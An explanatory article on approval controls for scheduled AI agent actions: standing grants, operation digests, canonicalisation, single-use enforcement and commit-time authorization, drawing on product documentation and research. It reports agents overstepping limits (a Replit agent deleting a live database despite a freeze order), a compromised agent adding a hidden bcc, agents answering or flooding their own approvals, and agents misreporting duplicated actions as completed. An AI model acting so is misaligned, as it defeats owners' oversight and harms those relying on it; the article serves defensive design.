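# Approving Scheduled AI Agent Actions: One-Time Consent, Standing Grants and Re-Approval After Changes

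## What does it mean to approve an action that an agent repeats on a schedule?

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that can act as well as write. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "send this email to this address", and ordinary software around the model carries out the request. Before doing so, the software can pause and ask a person to approve it. The screen or message that asks for approval is an approval card, and the person who answers it is the approver.

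A recurring job is a saved instruction that an agent carries out repeatedly, either at set times or when an event such as a new email triggers it. Each execution is called a run, and it can start while the owner is asleep. The job definition is the stored settings that determine what the job does: its instructions, schedule, tools, model, accounts and files. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people host on their own machines, a long-running process outside the model starts the runs, and a database stores the job definitions and the history of past runs, as OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains.

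For example, a small firm might have an agent that prepares a weekly report. Every Friday it runs a command such as `python3 report.py --week 49` in a fixed folder and emails the result to the firm's accountant. The week number changes each time, so the next command ends in 50. The owner would rightly call this the same job, but each week's command and email are new operations, where an operation is one concrete act with all its details. An owner who approved the first week's operations has not clearly approved the next week's.

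### Asking when nobody is there

In a live session, the approver has usually just typed the request, remembers what it was for and can answer within seconds. In a scheduled run, nobody is waiting to answer, so the approval card may reach the owner hours later on a phone, or reach nobody. The software needs a rule for late or missing answers.

The simplest rule for a scheduled action that still needs approval is to refuse it. Squirro's *Scheduled Tasks and Approvals*, the documentation of a business AI product, says that when a tool needs approval and no rule covers it, the product asks the user during a live conversation but refuses the call during a scheduled run. The agent is told of the refusal and plans around it, so the rest of the run continues. Administrators can instead choose "defer", which pauses the run until someone approves and then resumes it from where it stopped. OpenAI's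 *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a similar pause. A refusal leaves the accountant without a report, while a pause delays the report, and the situation may have changed by the time the owner answers the request.

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, warns that a program started by a plain scheduler or a build server has no one to ask for approval, and that it has an approval step only if the builder writes one.

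For the cloud version of scheduled tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic does not treat creating a task as approval of what the agent does when the task runs. The model receives the saved instruction as its assignment, but the trigger shows only that an authorised session stored the text earlier, so the text cannot count as consent to any action during the run. This seems right, because an owner who writes "email the report to the accountant" has not yet seen the report or the address that the agent will pick.

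### Allow once, always allow, deny

Approval cards usually offer some version of three answers. "Deny" stops the operation. "Allow once" gives a one-time approval, which lets one operation run once. "Always allow" creates a standing grant, which lets later runs repeat an approved operation without asking again. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also lists "Allow low-risk actions", which approves the current action and allows future low-risk actions on the same connected account.

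Products mostly agree on what "deny" and "once" mean. They do not agree on "always", and the differences are large.

The narrowest meaning is in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. If the approval card comes from a scheduled job, "always" covers only that job and that exact operation. The owner of the Friday report would press it in week 49 and get a new card in week 50, because two characters in the command have changed. If the card comes from an ordinary OpenClaw session, "always" covers the exact command in the folder where the person approved it and isn't tied to any job. When OpenClaw hosts Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "Allow Always" can cover one tool on one connected server with any arguments. If the report went out through an email tool approved this way, choosing "Allow Always" for one message to the accountant would also approve later messages to anybody.

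Claude Code's desktop app saves an "Always allow" answer with the individual task, where the owner can later review and revoke it. In ChatGPT, "Always allow" applies to a connected personal account and lets OpenAI's agent take supported future actions through it without repeated prompts. OpenAI does not offer this option to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* uses the phrase for permission to take all actions on one website, though the browser extension still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

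So the same word can permit a single 27-character command or most of what an email account can do. Neither suits the Friday report. The owner wants to approve the same script, in the same folder, with a week number that goes up by one, and can't specify that with a plain "always" button.

### What current products do by default

In November 2026 the defaults for a scheduled run were as follows.

| Product | Default | If a prompt appears and nobody answers |
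|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code task on the user's own computer | The user's general Claude Code settings apply, unless the task has its own permission mode | The run stalls |
| Anthropic: Claude Code task in the cloud | A classifier model allows or blocks operations that would otherwise wait for a person | The run waits |
| OpenClaw: scheduled command on the main host | No ordinary prompts | With prompts switched on, the run waits if a reviewer's app is connected; otherwise OpenClaw denies the command at once |
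| OpenAI: ChatGPT scheduled task | Sending a message or changing outside data may need approval | The task pauses |

OpenClaw's default is the most permissive of these. Unless the owner changes it, `python3 report.py --week 49` runs every Friday without anyone's approval. Inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), OpenClaw blocks commands by default. If the owner turns on approval prompts, those for scheduled runs appear only in OpenClaw's control panel, its apps and other programs that have declared they can handle approvals. OpenClaw never sends them to chat channels, because they would reappear there at every run.

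For desktop tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic recommends that the owner create the task, start it once by hand, watch for prompts and select "always allow" for each, so that future runs skip most of them. This is practical because the owner can make the decision while at the keyboard. But during that trial run, the owner sees week 49's command and week 49's email. Whether the approval helps in week 50 depends on how broadly the software saved it, and if it saved it broadly, the owner approved more than was on the screen. The method doesn't work for tools whose settings require user interaction. These prompt on every call and offer no "always" option, so a run that uses one stalls each time. Anthropic also lists "the previous run was still in progress" among the reasons for a skipped run, so one unanswered prompt could plausibly mean that the accountant misses the following week's report too.

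Anthropic's documentation of cloud runs has changed recently. A comparison table in *Run prompts on a schedule*, from October 2026, lists them as having no permission prompts. According to the November documentation, a classifier normally takes the approver's place, but the run still stops for a person when an action matches a rule that requires asking, or when the classifier has blocked actions often enough to reach a threshold. The owner does not choose a permission mode when creating the task, but does control which code repositories, network access and connectors (links to services such as Slack) the agent has. Anthropic includes all of the user's connectors by default, and the agent can write through them as well as read. In the run history, "Succeeded" means that the session ended without a reported failure. Work that the agent could not complete appears only in the transcript, so a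 Friday run whose email was never sent could still be listed as "Succeeded".

Codex has its own scheduler. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Automations* warned that background runs in full-access mode may change files, run commands and use the network without asking.

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, handle purchases more strictly than messages. Through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for dots, the user must confirm each purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026), so a repeat order needs the same confirmation as the first. Users can review the items and the total cost before they confirm. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases, which would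 amount to a standing grant to spend money. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases outside Wallet, using cards already saved on merchants' websites.

Whether a dot needs new approval for each message depends on its settings. Engadget's launch article, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reports that dots come with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, that users can write their own, and that ChatGPT's existing app controls govern what a dot may do in a connected account. So a second email to the accountant may or may not bring up a new approval card, depending on what the owner has set for that account. Tom's Guide suggests telling the dot in writing that approval of one message does not extend to future ones. Research that a dot starts on its own uses read-only tools and cannot send anything.

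That is a sensible instruction, but a model can fail to follow it. The UT Austin slides describe a July 2025 incident on Replit, a coding platform, in which an agent ran a destructive change against the live database after a user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes. The agent erased records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, though the data turned out to be recoverable. The safeguards the slides list as missing include technical enforcement of the freeze, separate credentials for the test and live systems, and human review of the exact change before it ran.

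### Three places where an approval can fail

An approval involves what the approver sees, what the system records as approved, and what finally runs. These should match, but any one of them can be wrong even when the other two are correct.

An approval card is a partial display if it omits, shortens or paraphrases details that affect the outcome. For example, the Friday card might read "Send weekly report to accountant" but leave out a second recipient who is copied on the email. Even if the system records both addresses and sends exactly what it recorded, the owner never agreed to the second recipient. Some shortening is routine. OpenClaw trims long text in its card previews but checks later runs against the full command, so its record can be more exact than what the approver read.

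In this example, the card shows the whole command, but the system stores permission to run `python3` with any arguments. The owner agreed to one command, and the agent now has permission to run any Python program it can reach. The UT Austin slides propose a strict rule that an approval should cover "one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal". Their example of a bad request is "fix grades and notify everyone", where the agent works out which grades and which people only after it has permission. It takes some thought to decide what a record must contain to avoid this, because even the short Friday command depends on things its text does not mention.

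Editing a script can change what an approved command does. Suppose an approval card for a command that runs `report.py` goes out on Friday morning, a colleague edits the script, and the owner approves the card after lunch. The command is identical on the card, in the record and at launch, but it now runs a different program. To guard against this, the UT Austin slides pair each fact that the human reviewed with a test to repeat just before execution, such as whether the file is unchanged and whether the recipient list still resolves to the same person. If a test fails, the software should stop and prepare a new request. In a live session, such a change seldom has more than a few minutes to happen. But a card from a scheduled run can go unanswered all day, and a standing grant may stay in force for months while people keep editing the files it depends on.

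## What must an approval record contain to cover one exact operation?

Suppose the owner of the Friday job wants to approve only this week's email to the accountant. The software must then record the email in enough detail that no other email would match the record. Engineers call this binding, which ties the approval to one operation and stops it from authorising another. The record, called a descriptor, describes the operation completely in a fixed, structured format. The main difficulty is choosing its fields, because the software can't distinguish two operations that differ only in a detail the descriptor omits.

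### The fields for the Friday email

The first part of the record comes from the tool call, which contains the tool's name, `send_email`, and its arguments (the recipients, subject, body and attachment). The record must include the name because other tools accept the same arguments. If the mail program has one tool that saves a draft and another that sends a message, an owner who approved saving a draft to the accountant has not approved sending it.

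The descriptor must also include all the arguments. If it held only the recipient and the subject, the agent could change the body after the owner approved the email, and the approval would still match. For the attachment, the descriptor needs a fingerprint of the file's contents as well as its name. With only the name `week-49.pdf`, the approval would cover whatever file has that name when the email goes out.

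The list of recipients has to include everyone who will get a copy. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) give an example very close to the Friday job in *Approve What, Exactly?*. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent sends it with a blind copy to an outside address. The extra address is in a separate `bcc` argument, so a check that reads only `to` misses it. ASU (Agent Step-Up), the approval system they built for their experiments, gathers every recipient, account, web address and file path from all the arguments into one list of targets. The descriptor should also hold the address rather than the contact name, because "our accountant" in an address book may be somebody else by next spring.

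Several other facts affect the outcome but may not appear in the tool call, including the sending account and the job that makes the call. An agent connected to both the company mailbox and the owner's private one could send the approved text from the wrong address. Similarly, a payment could leave the wrong bank account. If the firm also has a monthly tax job that writes to the accountant, that job could use an approval meant for the Friday report unless the record names the job it covers.

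The working folder determines which file a short name like `week-49.pdf` refers to. Environment settings are named values that a program reads when it starts, such as the mail server's address. If the record omits these settings, someone can change that address after approval, and the same email will go through a different server, whose operator may be able to read it.

The remaining fields, including the issue and expiry times, describe the permission. Without an expiry time, the agent could still use an approval from week 49 to send the email in March. The issue time shows whether the owner decided before or after a given change. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), which proposes signed approval records, includes a sample record in which the request lapses after 15 minutes. That is reasonable for the sample's $2.4 million bank transfer, which someone in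 a finance department is presumably waiting to approve. Scheduled jobs need longer windows, because a request from a Friday run that starts at six in the morning would lapse before the owner was awake.

The last field is a single-use number, or nonce. If the mail server times out and the agent tries again, the two attempts have the same recipients, text and attachment. Without a fresh number, one approval covers both, and the accountant may get the report twice. A duplicate report does little harm, but a duplicate payment can be serious. Schrock requires at least 128 random bits, enough that nobody could guess the number. The number helps only if some component keeps a record of the numbers it has already accepted.

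Schrock also includes an "audience", the address of the system that is supposed to act on the approval, so that another system cannot accept it. An earlier revision mentioned this field in its summary but left it out of the sample record, and the August 2026 revision corrects the omission. Someone adding an approval step to an office agent could make the same mistake.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, describes a tool call with much the same fields: the operation, its target, its arguments, the permitted scope, and the time and session. It adds the chain of people and agents who passed the authority along, and evidence of where the request came from. Both additions would matter if the Friday agent handed the email to a second agent to send.

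A short descriptor for the email could look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "send_email",
  "account": "reports@firm.example",
  "to": ["accountant@books.example"],
  "cc": [],
  "bcc": [],
  "subject": "Weekly report, week 49",
  "body": "The report for week 49 is attached.",
  "attachment": {
    "path": "/srv/reports/week-49.pdf",
    "contents": "(digest of the PDF)"
  },
  "job": "friday-report",
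  "folder": "/srv/reports",
  "environment": {"MAIL_SERVER": "smtp.firm.example"}
}
```

A second, smaller record holds the permission:

```json
{
  "operation": "(digest of the descriptor)",
  "issued_at": "2026-12-04T06:02:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z",
  "nonce": "(fresh random number)"
}
```

Schrock divides the material in roughly this way. The division lets the software build a descriptor from the email it is about to send and compare it with the approved one, without using the times or the random number (nonce). ASU differs slightly in that its descriptor includes the issue and expiry times, while the nonce is in the message that the approver's device signs.

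### Canonicalisation

An agent can write the same email in different ways. It might list the subject before the recipient on one attempt and after it on the next, or put a line break between them. The software compares bytes, so it would treat these versions as different operations. Canonicalisation solves this by writing every version of the same operation in one form.

The usual method for JSON, the text format of the two records above, is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published in 2020 as RFC 8785. It sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and line breaks between fields, and writes each number in one standard way. It keeps list items in their original order, so if the Friday email had two recipients whose order didn't matter, the software would have to sort them before applying the scheme.

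*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for a checkpoint between agents and the tools they use, compares three variants of an email. Two have the same fields in different orders and produce the same canonical text, as they should. The third has a trailing space after the body and an extra empty field, and Fatmi's software treats it as the same email too. RFC 8785 alone would not, because it leaves the text inside a field unchanged.

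Removing a trailing space is harmless in an email, but in a file name it can change which file is used. Removing an empty field is safe only if the tool treats empty and absent fields alike, and some tools fill in a default when a field is absent. If the software ignores too few differences between operations, the owner sees a second approval card for an operation that hasn't really changed. Ignoring too many is worse, because an approval for one operation can then be used for another.

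The rules in ASU depend on the kind of argument. It turns file paths into full paths and lower-cases email addresses. It stores a shell command as a list of separate words, so that it is clear where one argument ends and the next begins. It refuses any argument that the tool's definition does not list. If a mail tool gained a new `reply_to` argument, ASU would block calls that used it until someone updated the definition.

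ASU's rule for web addresses looks risky. It keeps only the scheme, host, port and path, which as described leaves out everything after a question mark. Many web services put the details of the request there, so two different requests would look the same unless another field preserves that part.

Programs can write the same number differently, which causes mismatches. Python's standard JSON library writes the number one as `1.0` when it is stored as a decimal, while RFC 8785 requires `1`. Kodathala and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in Microsoft's approval software, where three of five sample decimals would give a different result in a checker written in another language. The mismatch makes valid approvals fail but doesn't let invalid ones through, so it is more a nuisance than a danger. Schrock's sample record avoids the problem by storing the amount as text, `"2400000.00"`.

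### From descriptor to digest

Once the descriptor has a canonical form, the software computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any recorded detail changes. All the designs here use SHA-256, a standard function that turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. Kodathala and colleagues write the calculation as

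`h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))`

where Δ is the descriptor and JCS stands for the RFC 8785 scheme. Comparing two emails with long attachments then takes one comparison of 64 characters.

| Edit to the Friday email | Does the digest change? |
|---|---|
| The subject names week 50 | Yes |
| The agent adds a blind copy | Yes |
| `week-49.pdf` keeps its name, but one figure inside it changes | Yes, because the descriptor includes a digest of the file |
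| The agent lists the subject before the recipient | No, because RFC 8785 sorts the names |
| The accountant's address gains a capital letter | Yes under RFC 8785 alone; no if the software lower-cases addresses first, as ASU does |
| The agent gives a new reason for sending the email | No, as long as the reason stays outside the descriptor |
| The accountant starts forwarding this mailbox to a colleague | No, because nothing in the descriptor depends on it |

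In ASU, the approver's phone holds a passkey, a private key that it uses only after a fingerprint, PIN or similar check. The phone uses this key to sign a second digest, which the software computes from `h`, an approval number, the nonce, a fixed label for this type of approval and, if the owner has agreed to future operations, a digest of those terms. The software puts these values in named fields and canonicalises them. Joining them end to end would be ambiguous, because "12" followed by "3" gives the same characters as "1" followed by "23", so one signature could fit two different approvals.

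### Dynamic linking in EU payment law

This problem arose in banking before it arose with AI agents. If a one-time code proves only that the customer is present, a thief who intercepts it can use it for a different payment. The EU's remedy is dynamic linking, which Kodathala and colleagues use as the template for their design.

Under Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018; current consolidated version September 2023), a payment provider must tell the customer the amount and the payee when the customer authorises a remote electronic payment. The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee, and the code the provider accepts must correspond to what the customer originally agreed to. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the provider may accept each code only once.

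So the law covers how an approval is displayed, recorded and reused, and the record has only two essential fields. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the regulation does not prescribe a technical solution and that the code need not be computed on the payer's device.

Two details are useful for recurring jobs. A customer may approve a batch of payments at once, with a code specific to the total and the named payees. On that wording, the code need not fix how the total is divided among them. Article 14 covers a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, so a payment whose amount changes every week does not qualify. The provider must authenticate the customer fully when the customer creates the series, amends it or starts it for the first time, but may skip this for later payments.

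The EU is about to replace the law behind these rules. The Council of the EU's April 2026 compromise text of the new Payment Services Regulation keeps the link to "a specific amount and a specific payee". For some recurring transfers requested by the payee, it would also let the amount vary without fresh authentication if the customer has agreed in advance, with authentication, to when and how it can vary. Parliament is provisionally due to vote on the regulation on 14 December 2026, and it would apply 21 months after entering into force, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The 2018 rules therefore still apply, and probably will until at least late 2028.

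Payment law can specify which fields matter because a payment is mostly an amount and a payee. The agent designs bind the approval to every argument, since a harmful change to an email could be in the body, the attachment or the blind-copy list, and a single changed character could make a shell command harmful.

### Seven properties of a sound approval

A complete record is only part of what makes an approval trustworthy. Kodathala and colleagues set out seven properties, which in plain words are:

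1. Agent independence: the agent cannot read, forge or reuse the approval, answer the request itself, or alter what the approver sees. A "reply yes to continue" in a chat that the agent can write to fails this.
2. Effect binding: the operation that runs has the same digest as the one the approver signed.
3. Freshness and single use: each approval has a nonce and an expiry time, and it leads to at most one execution.
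4. Trusted rendering: software outside the agent's control produces the approval card from the descriptor, different operations produce visibly different cards, and any text from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
5. Non-repudiation: an outsider who has only the approver's public key can check that the approver's device signed this digest for this approval.
6. Scope integrity: a standing grant covers only operations that match every approved argument, apart from fields that the approver has explicitly left open within a limit. It also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry date.
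7. Flood resistance: the agent cannot win approval by asking again and again, because the system limits the rate and number of requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals.

Binding, freshness, non-repudiation and scope depend mostly on what the record contains. Flood resistance depends on the approval software's limits, and independence depends on where that software runs. An office agent could have a perfect descriptor for the Friday email and still answer its own approval request.

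Kodathala and colleagues checked several of these properties with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a security protocol for attacks and can prove that the model has none. All 53 statements they tested came out as expected. The tests also showed that binding and single use can fail independently. When an approval covered a whole session instead of one operation, binding failed but single use still held. When they removed only the step that uses up an approval, only single use failed.

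The proofs assume that the approver decides from the trusted part of the card, not the agent's explanation; that only the real owner can register the first passkey; and that the web page requesting the signature shows the operation the phone is about to sign. Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was dropped. The last is needed because a phone signs the digest without displaying what it stands for, so a valid signature is good evidence about the device but weaker evidence about what the person saw.

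### How the current designs differ

Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that ASU did not introduce the idea of a digest for each approved operation, and they name two designs as the closest to theirs. One is Microsoft's action-bound approval design, ADR 0030 (an "architecture decision record", a software team's written record of a design choice), which the project accepted in June 2026. The other is *SUDP* (2026), by Yu, Geng, Zeng and Knottenbelt, a protocol that lets an agent use passwords and keys without ever seeing them.

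Other proposals are Internet-Drafts, working papers posted through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Schrock's proposal for authorization receipts is one. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a digest that lets an outside party match an event, such as a payment, to an earlier approval.

| Design | What the digest or signed record covers | Who signs | Status |
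|---|---|---|---|
| ASU, by Kodathala and colleagues | Tool, typed arguments, all targets, user, agent, session, claimed origin, times | The approver's passkey | Research prototype with public code |
| Microsoft's ADR 0030 | The whole action | No approver signature over the operation | Accepted design with working code |
| *SUDP* | One operation and a fresh single-use token | The user's authenticator | Specification without experiments |
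| Authorization receipt, by Schrock | Action, target, parameters, policy version, audience, times, nonce | The approver's own key | Internet-Draft, expires 10 February 2027 |
| Action digest, by Toraman | Ten values, including the approval record, the parameters, the permission to execute and a nonce | Nobody signs the digest; the approval software signs the record behind it | Internet-Draft, expires 15 February 2027 |

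None of the drafts is an adopted standard. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months, its author can replace it at any time, and under the standard notice on each one, readers should cite it only as "work in progress". Schrock and Toraman both mark their drafts as intended for the standards track, but that is their own aim, not an IETF decision.

In the Microsoft design, changing any part of the action after approval causes a digest mismatch, and the operation does not run. The design also does not accept a language model's output in place of human approval. The lack of an approver's signature may not matter much for a small firm that runs everything on its own machines, but it would matter if the firm later had to show an outsider, such as an auditor, that the owner personally approved a payment.

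*SUDP* has the user sign a grant for one operation together with a fresh token. A separate custodian, rather than the agent, checks the grant, uses up the token and then uses the password or key. For the Friday email, the custodian would log in to the mail account and return only the permitted result to the agent. This seems an advantage over a record alone, because an agent that ignores the approval step doesn't have the password it would need to send the email.

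Schrock and Toraman disagree about who should sign. In Schrock's draft, the approver holds the key, and the company that runs the approval service cannot forge a signature. In Toraman's, the approval software signs a record that names the approver. Toraman acknowledges that this signature shows only that the software issued the record, not who physically approved the action. Schrock's draft doesn't cover how a key is linked to a real person either, so whoever runs the directory of approvers has to vouch for that link.

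Toraman also explains that a digest of the arguments alone is not enough, because the same arguments can recur on a retry, in another customer's account or under a different approval, and would produce the same digest each time. By contrast, the Internet-Draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) defines an optional action reference that covers the agent, the type of action, the required scope and the time, but not the arguments. Two emails to different people could share that reference if the other values matched. The reference is meant to let two checking systems recognise that they looked at the same action, so leaving out the arguments isn't a security hole in itself, but using the reference as an approval would be a mistake.

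Another draft, *OASNT* (2026), requires one digest for the action and a second for the text that the human read. Schrock makes something similar optional. Keeping both digests makes it possible to check later whether the owner's card mentioned the blind copy.

Each design arranges different fields in a different way, so the same email produces a different digest in each. Schrock therefore tells verifiers not to compare a receipt's digest directly with one from another protocol. They must first translate the action by an exact, agreed mapping, and if the mapping is missing or loses information, they must not treat the two actions as the same. Until the industry settles on one format, an approval from one product will be of little use in another.

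### What a matching digest leaves open

A matching digest proves only that two records are the same. If the agent picks the accountant's old address and the owner approves it without noticing, the digest will still match and the report will go to the old address. Schrock notes that checking a receipt offline cannot establish whether the approver understood the action, whether it was legal or safe, or whether it took place. Toraman gives a similar warning and adds that a digest can be correct for forged documents, so a verifier must first check the signatures on the underlying records.

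A digest also does not keep its contents secret. The Friday email follows a pattern, so an outsider who saw its digest could try likely versions until one matched. Toraman's nonce prevents this because the outsider would have to guess the random number too.

The other big limit is that a command's text can stay the same while what it runs or reads changes. A descriptor can contain every character of `python3 report.py --week 49` without recording a colleague's edit to the script. It may also not record a change in which program `python3` refers to, in the libraries the script loads, or in the settings, files and databases that the script and its libraries read. A file path can also mislead, because it may lead to a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, and someone can change where it points. Kodathala and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Wiz Research in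 which coding agents followed such a link to a different file from the one the approval dialog showed. ASU follows links to the real file before computing the digest, but only when the command runs on the same machine as the approval software.

Adding more digests helps up to a point. The descriptor can include the script's digest, and the firm can pin the exact versions of the libraries. But the descriptor can't sensibly include the digest of the sales database, because the report's purpose is to read this week's sales. Most useful recurring jobs also have some inputs that are supposed to change.

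A fairly simple solution for the Friday job is to require approval for the email instead of the command. The command can run first, in an environment where it can read the sales data and write a PDF but cannot send anything. The PDF then exists before the approval card goes out, so the owner can open it and the descriptor can pin its exact contents. This doesn't work for a command that does damage directly, such as one that deletes files or changes a live database. The owner has to approve that kind of command before anyone can see the result, and the descriptor can pin the script and the inputs that are meant to stay fixed, but not the outcome.

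## How does a system ensure that only the approved operation runs, and only once?

Suppose the Friday run starts at six in the morning and sends an approval card for the email to the owner's phone, and the owner approves it at noon. In those six hours, a colleague may have corrected a figure in the PDF, the accountant may have moved to another firm, or a second manager may have withdrawn permission to send the report. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which software checks a fact but acts on it after it has changed.

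A short deadline narrows the gap. In OpenClaw, a pending command approval expires after 30 minutes by default, and the command does not run. But scheduled jobs usually need longer, so the software has to repeat its checks after the wait. The enforcement point, a component outside the agent's control, checks the approval just before the operation runs.

### The order of the steps

A safe sequence has five steps:

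1. The software stores the complete operation and its digest where the agent cannot edit them.
2. It shows the approver that operation and records the decision together with the digest.
3. When the operation is due, the enforcement point checks that the approval matches the stored operation, that it is still in force, and that the facts it depended on still hold.
4. The enforcement point marks the approval as used.
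5. It runs the stored operation.

Steps 3 and 4 must run as a single database transaction so that no other process can act between them. Otherwise, two copies of the Friday job could each look up the approval, find it unused and send the email. With the transaction, the first copy changes the approval from "approved" to "used", and the second copy finds it used and stops.

Step 5 uses the stored operation because the agent might ask for something slightly different the second time. In ASU, by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent returns only an approval number, and the software runs the descriptor it stored earlier. If the agent resends the arguments and their digest differs, nothing runs.

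It is easy to do these steps in the wrong order. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026) records a repair to an AI agent extension for TYPO3, a system for managing websites. Before the repair, one of the extension's two approval screens didn't compare the digest of what the person had reviewed. The other compared it too early, before the software had claimed the run (reserved it so that no other process could continue it). If two managers opened the same card and both pressed "approve", the first approval would run the operation, and the agent would carry on until it needed permission for something else. The second manager's click could then approve an operation that this manager had never seen.

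The repaired version claims the run, reloads it, and only then compares the digests. Also, when the old version failed to save the record of who approved a change, it logged a warning and made the change anyway. TYPO3 now refuses to execute any operation that writes data without that record. After either kind of refusal, the run goes back to waiting, and the person can review the current operation.

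### A crash after the email has gone out

Even when the enforcement point follows the correct order and marks the approval as used before sending the email, a power failure can make it unclear whether the email was sent. Suppose the mail server accepts the email, but the firm's computer loses power before recording the success. After the restart, the database holds a used approval and no result, as it would if the power had failed after the approval was marked but before the email left.

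If the software sends the email again after the crash, the accountant may get two copies, but if it doesn't, the accountant may get none. Marking the approval as used before sending the email is safer than waiting for the mail server to answer, especially for payments, but it only guarantees that the software won't start the operation twice on one approval. If the software waits, the approval will still look unused after the crash, and the software will send the email again without asking anyone.

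An agent that gets no reply after sending an email can check the Sent folder before trying again, but the check can miss a request that is still on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of check on nine models over 25,930 episodes, in a simulation of six services, including mail and billing, with a hidden log of every action that took effect. The simulation introduced faults such as a lost reply or a delayed request. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was missing, the strongest models, instructed to act exactly once, duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, the same models found no trace of it, tried again, and caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes.

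Li also proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that an action runs exactly once. The network may have lost a request or only delayed it, and every check gives the same answer in both cases until the delayed request arrives. A program that is certain to finish the task must resend a lost request, so it will also resend a delayed one, and the original then arrives as a duplicate. If the program always finishes within a time T, and a completed action takes a time λ to show up in a search, any delay longer than T + λ produces a duplicate. Waiting before resending works if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few services document one.

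A better remedy is for the receiving service to accept an idempotency key, a unique value that the sender attaches to a request. The service acts on each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the sender can safely retry until it gets an answer. When Li let every action that changes data carry such a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying, which is a good reason for the enforcement point, rather than the agent, to attach the key. When Li added software that attached the key, 99% of episodes ended with every required action done exactly once. For an approved operation, the approval's nonce could serve as the key, because it is already unique.

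Email is one of the harder cases. In its original form, Li's simulated mail service accepts no keys, cannot recall a message, and has a Sent folder whose search runs two minutes behind. With a service like that, an email approved once can reach the accountant once, twice or not at all. The run history should record the outcome as "unknown", and someone should ask the accountant before approving another copy. The agent's own report is weak evidence, because 90% of the episodes in which an agent had duplicated an action ended with the agent reporting the task as completed.

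### Commit-time authorization

Step 3 requires "the facts it depended on" to hold, which is too vague to program. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a paper first posted in July, gives an exact rule called commit-time authorization. The commit is the moment at which an effect becomes permanent. At that moment, an approval must meet five conditions:

- It is still in force.
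- The facts it assumed, such as the contents of a script, are still true.
- Anything that had to happen first has finished.
- The request is exactly the operation that the approval covers.
- Nobody has cancelled the run, or the part of the run, that is making the request.

A single approval has to meet all five conditions. Suppose the owner approves `python3 report.py --week 49` when the script is at version 7. A colleague then edits the script, and a manager approves the same command for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. Software that checks each condition separately would find an approval in force (the owner's) and an approval for the current version (the manager's), so it would run the command, even though no approval still in force covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's own example, about a support ticket, has the same structure. The mistake appears only in cases built for the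 tests, not in the paper's collection of real incidents.

If one database holds both the approvals and the data to be changed, a single transaction can check the conditions and make the change. Often the approvals and the data belong to different services, and the approval service's answer may be out of date by the time the data service acts on it. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a single-use reservation. The approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation that specifies the exact operation, the current version of the data, an expiry time and a nonce. The data service then uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the change.

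If the owner withdraws permission just after the approval service issues a reservation, the operation can still run until the reservation expires. The proven limit is τ + 2ε after issue, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either service's clock. Stopping the operation immediately would require a way to recall reservations or a single transaction across both services.

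Reservations also need a receiving service that can check them, and an ordinary mail server can't. The firm could put its own small service in front of the mail server, but a crash between the two would again leave the firm unsure whether the email went out.

Santos-Grueiro checked the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The 139 theorems cover three main results: every accepted operation is backed by one complete approval, this remains true however often people revoke approvals or edit data between operations, and a reservation works only once and only for its own operation. The theorems describe a mathematical model and assume that every operation goes through the enforcement point, that the check and the change happen as one indivisible step, and that the services supplying the facts report them truthfully. They do not cover the Python programs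 used in the experiments or recovery from a crash.

The experiments show why the approval check and the change should be one indivisible step. In one set of 300 requests to a ticket service, some tests withdrew the approval after the last check but before the change. Two of the designs rechecked the approval outside the transaction that made the change, and both let the change through in all 15 of these tests. The design with reservations refused it in all 15.

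Santos-Grueiro tested whether models can watch for such changes themselves. He gave five models 18 tasks and told them in the prompt that they could make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. During a task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table gives the number of attempts in which the model still completed the task without valid permission.

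| Model | No signal | After a notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
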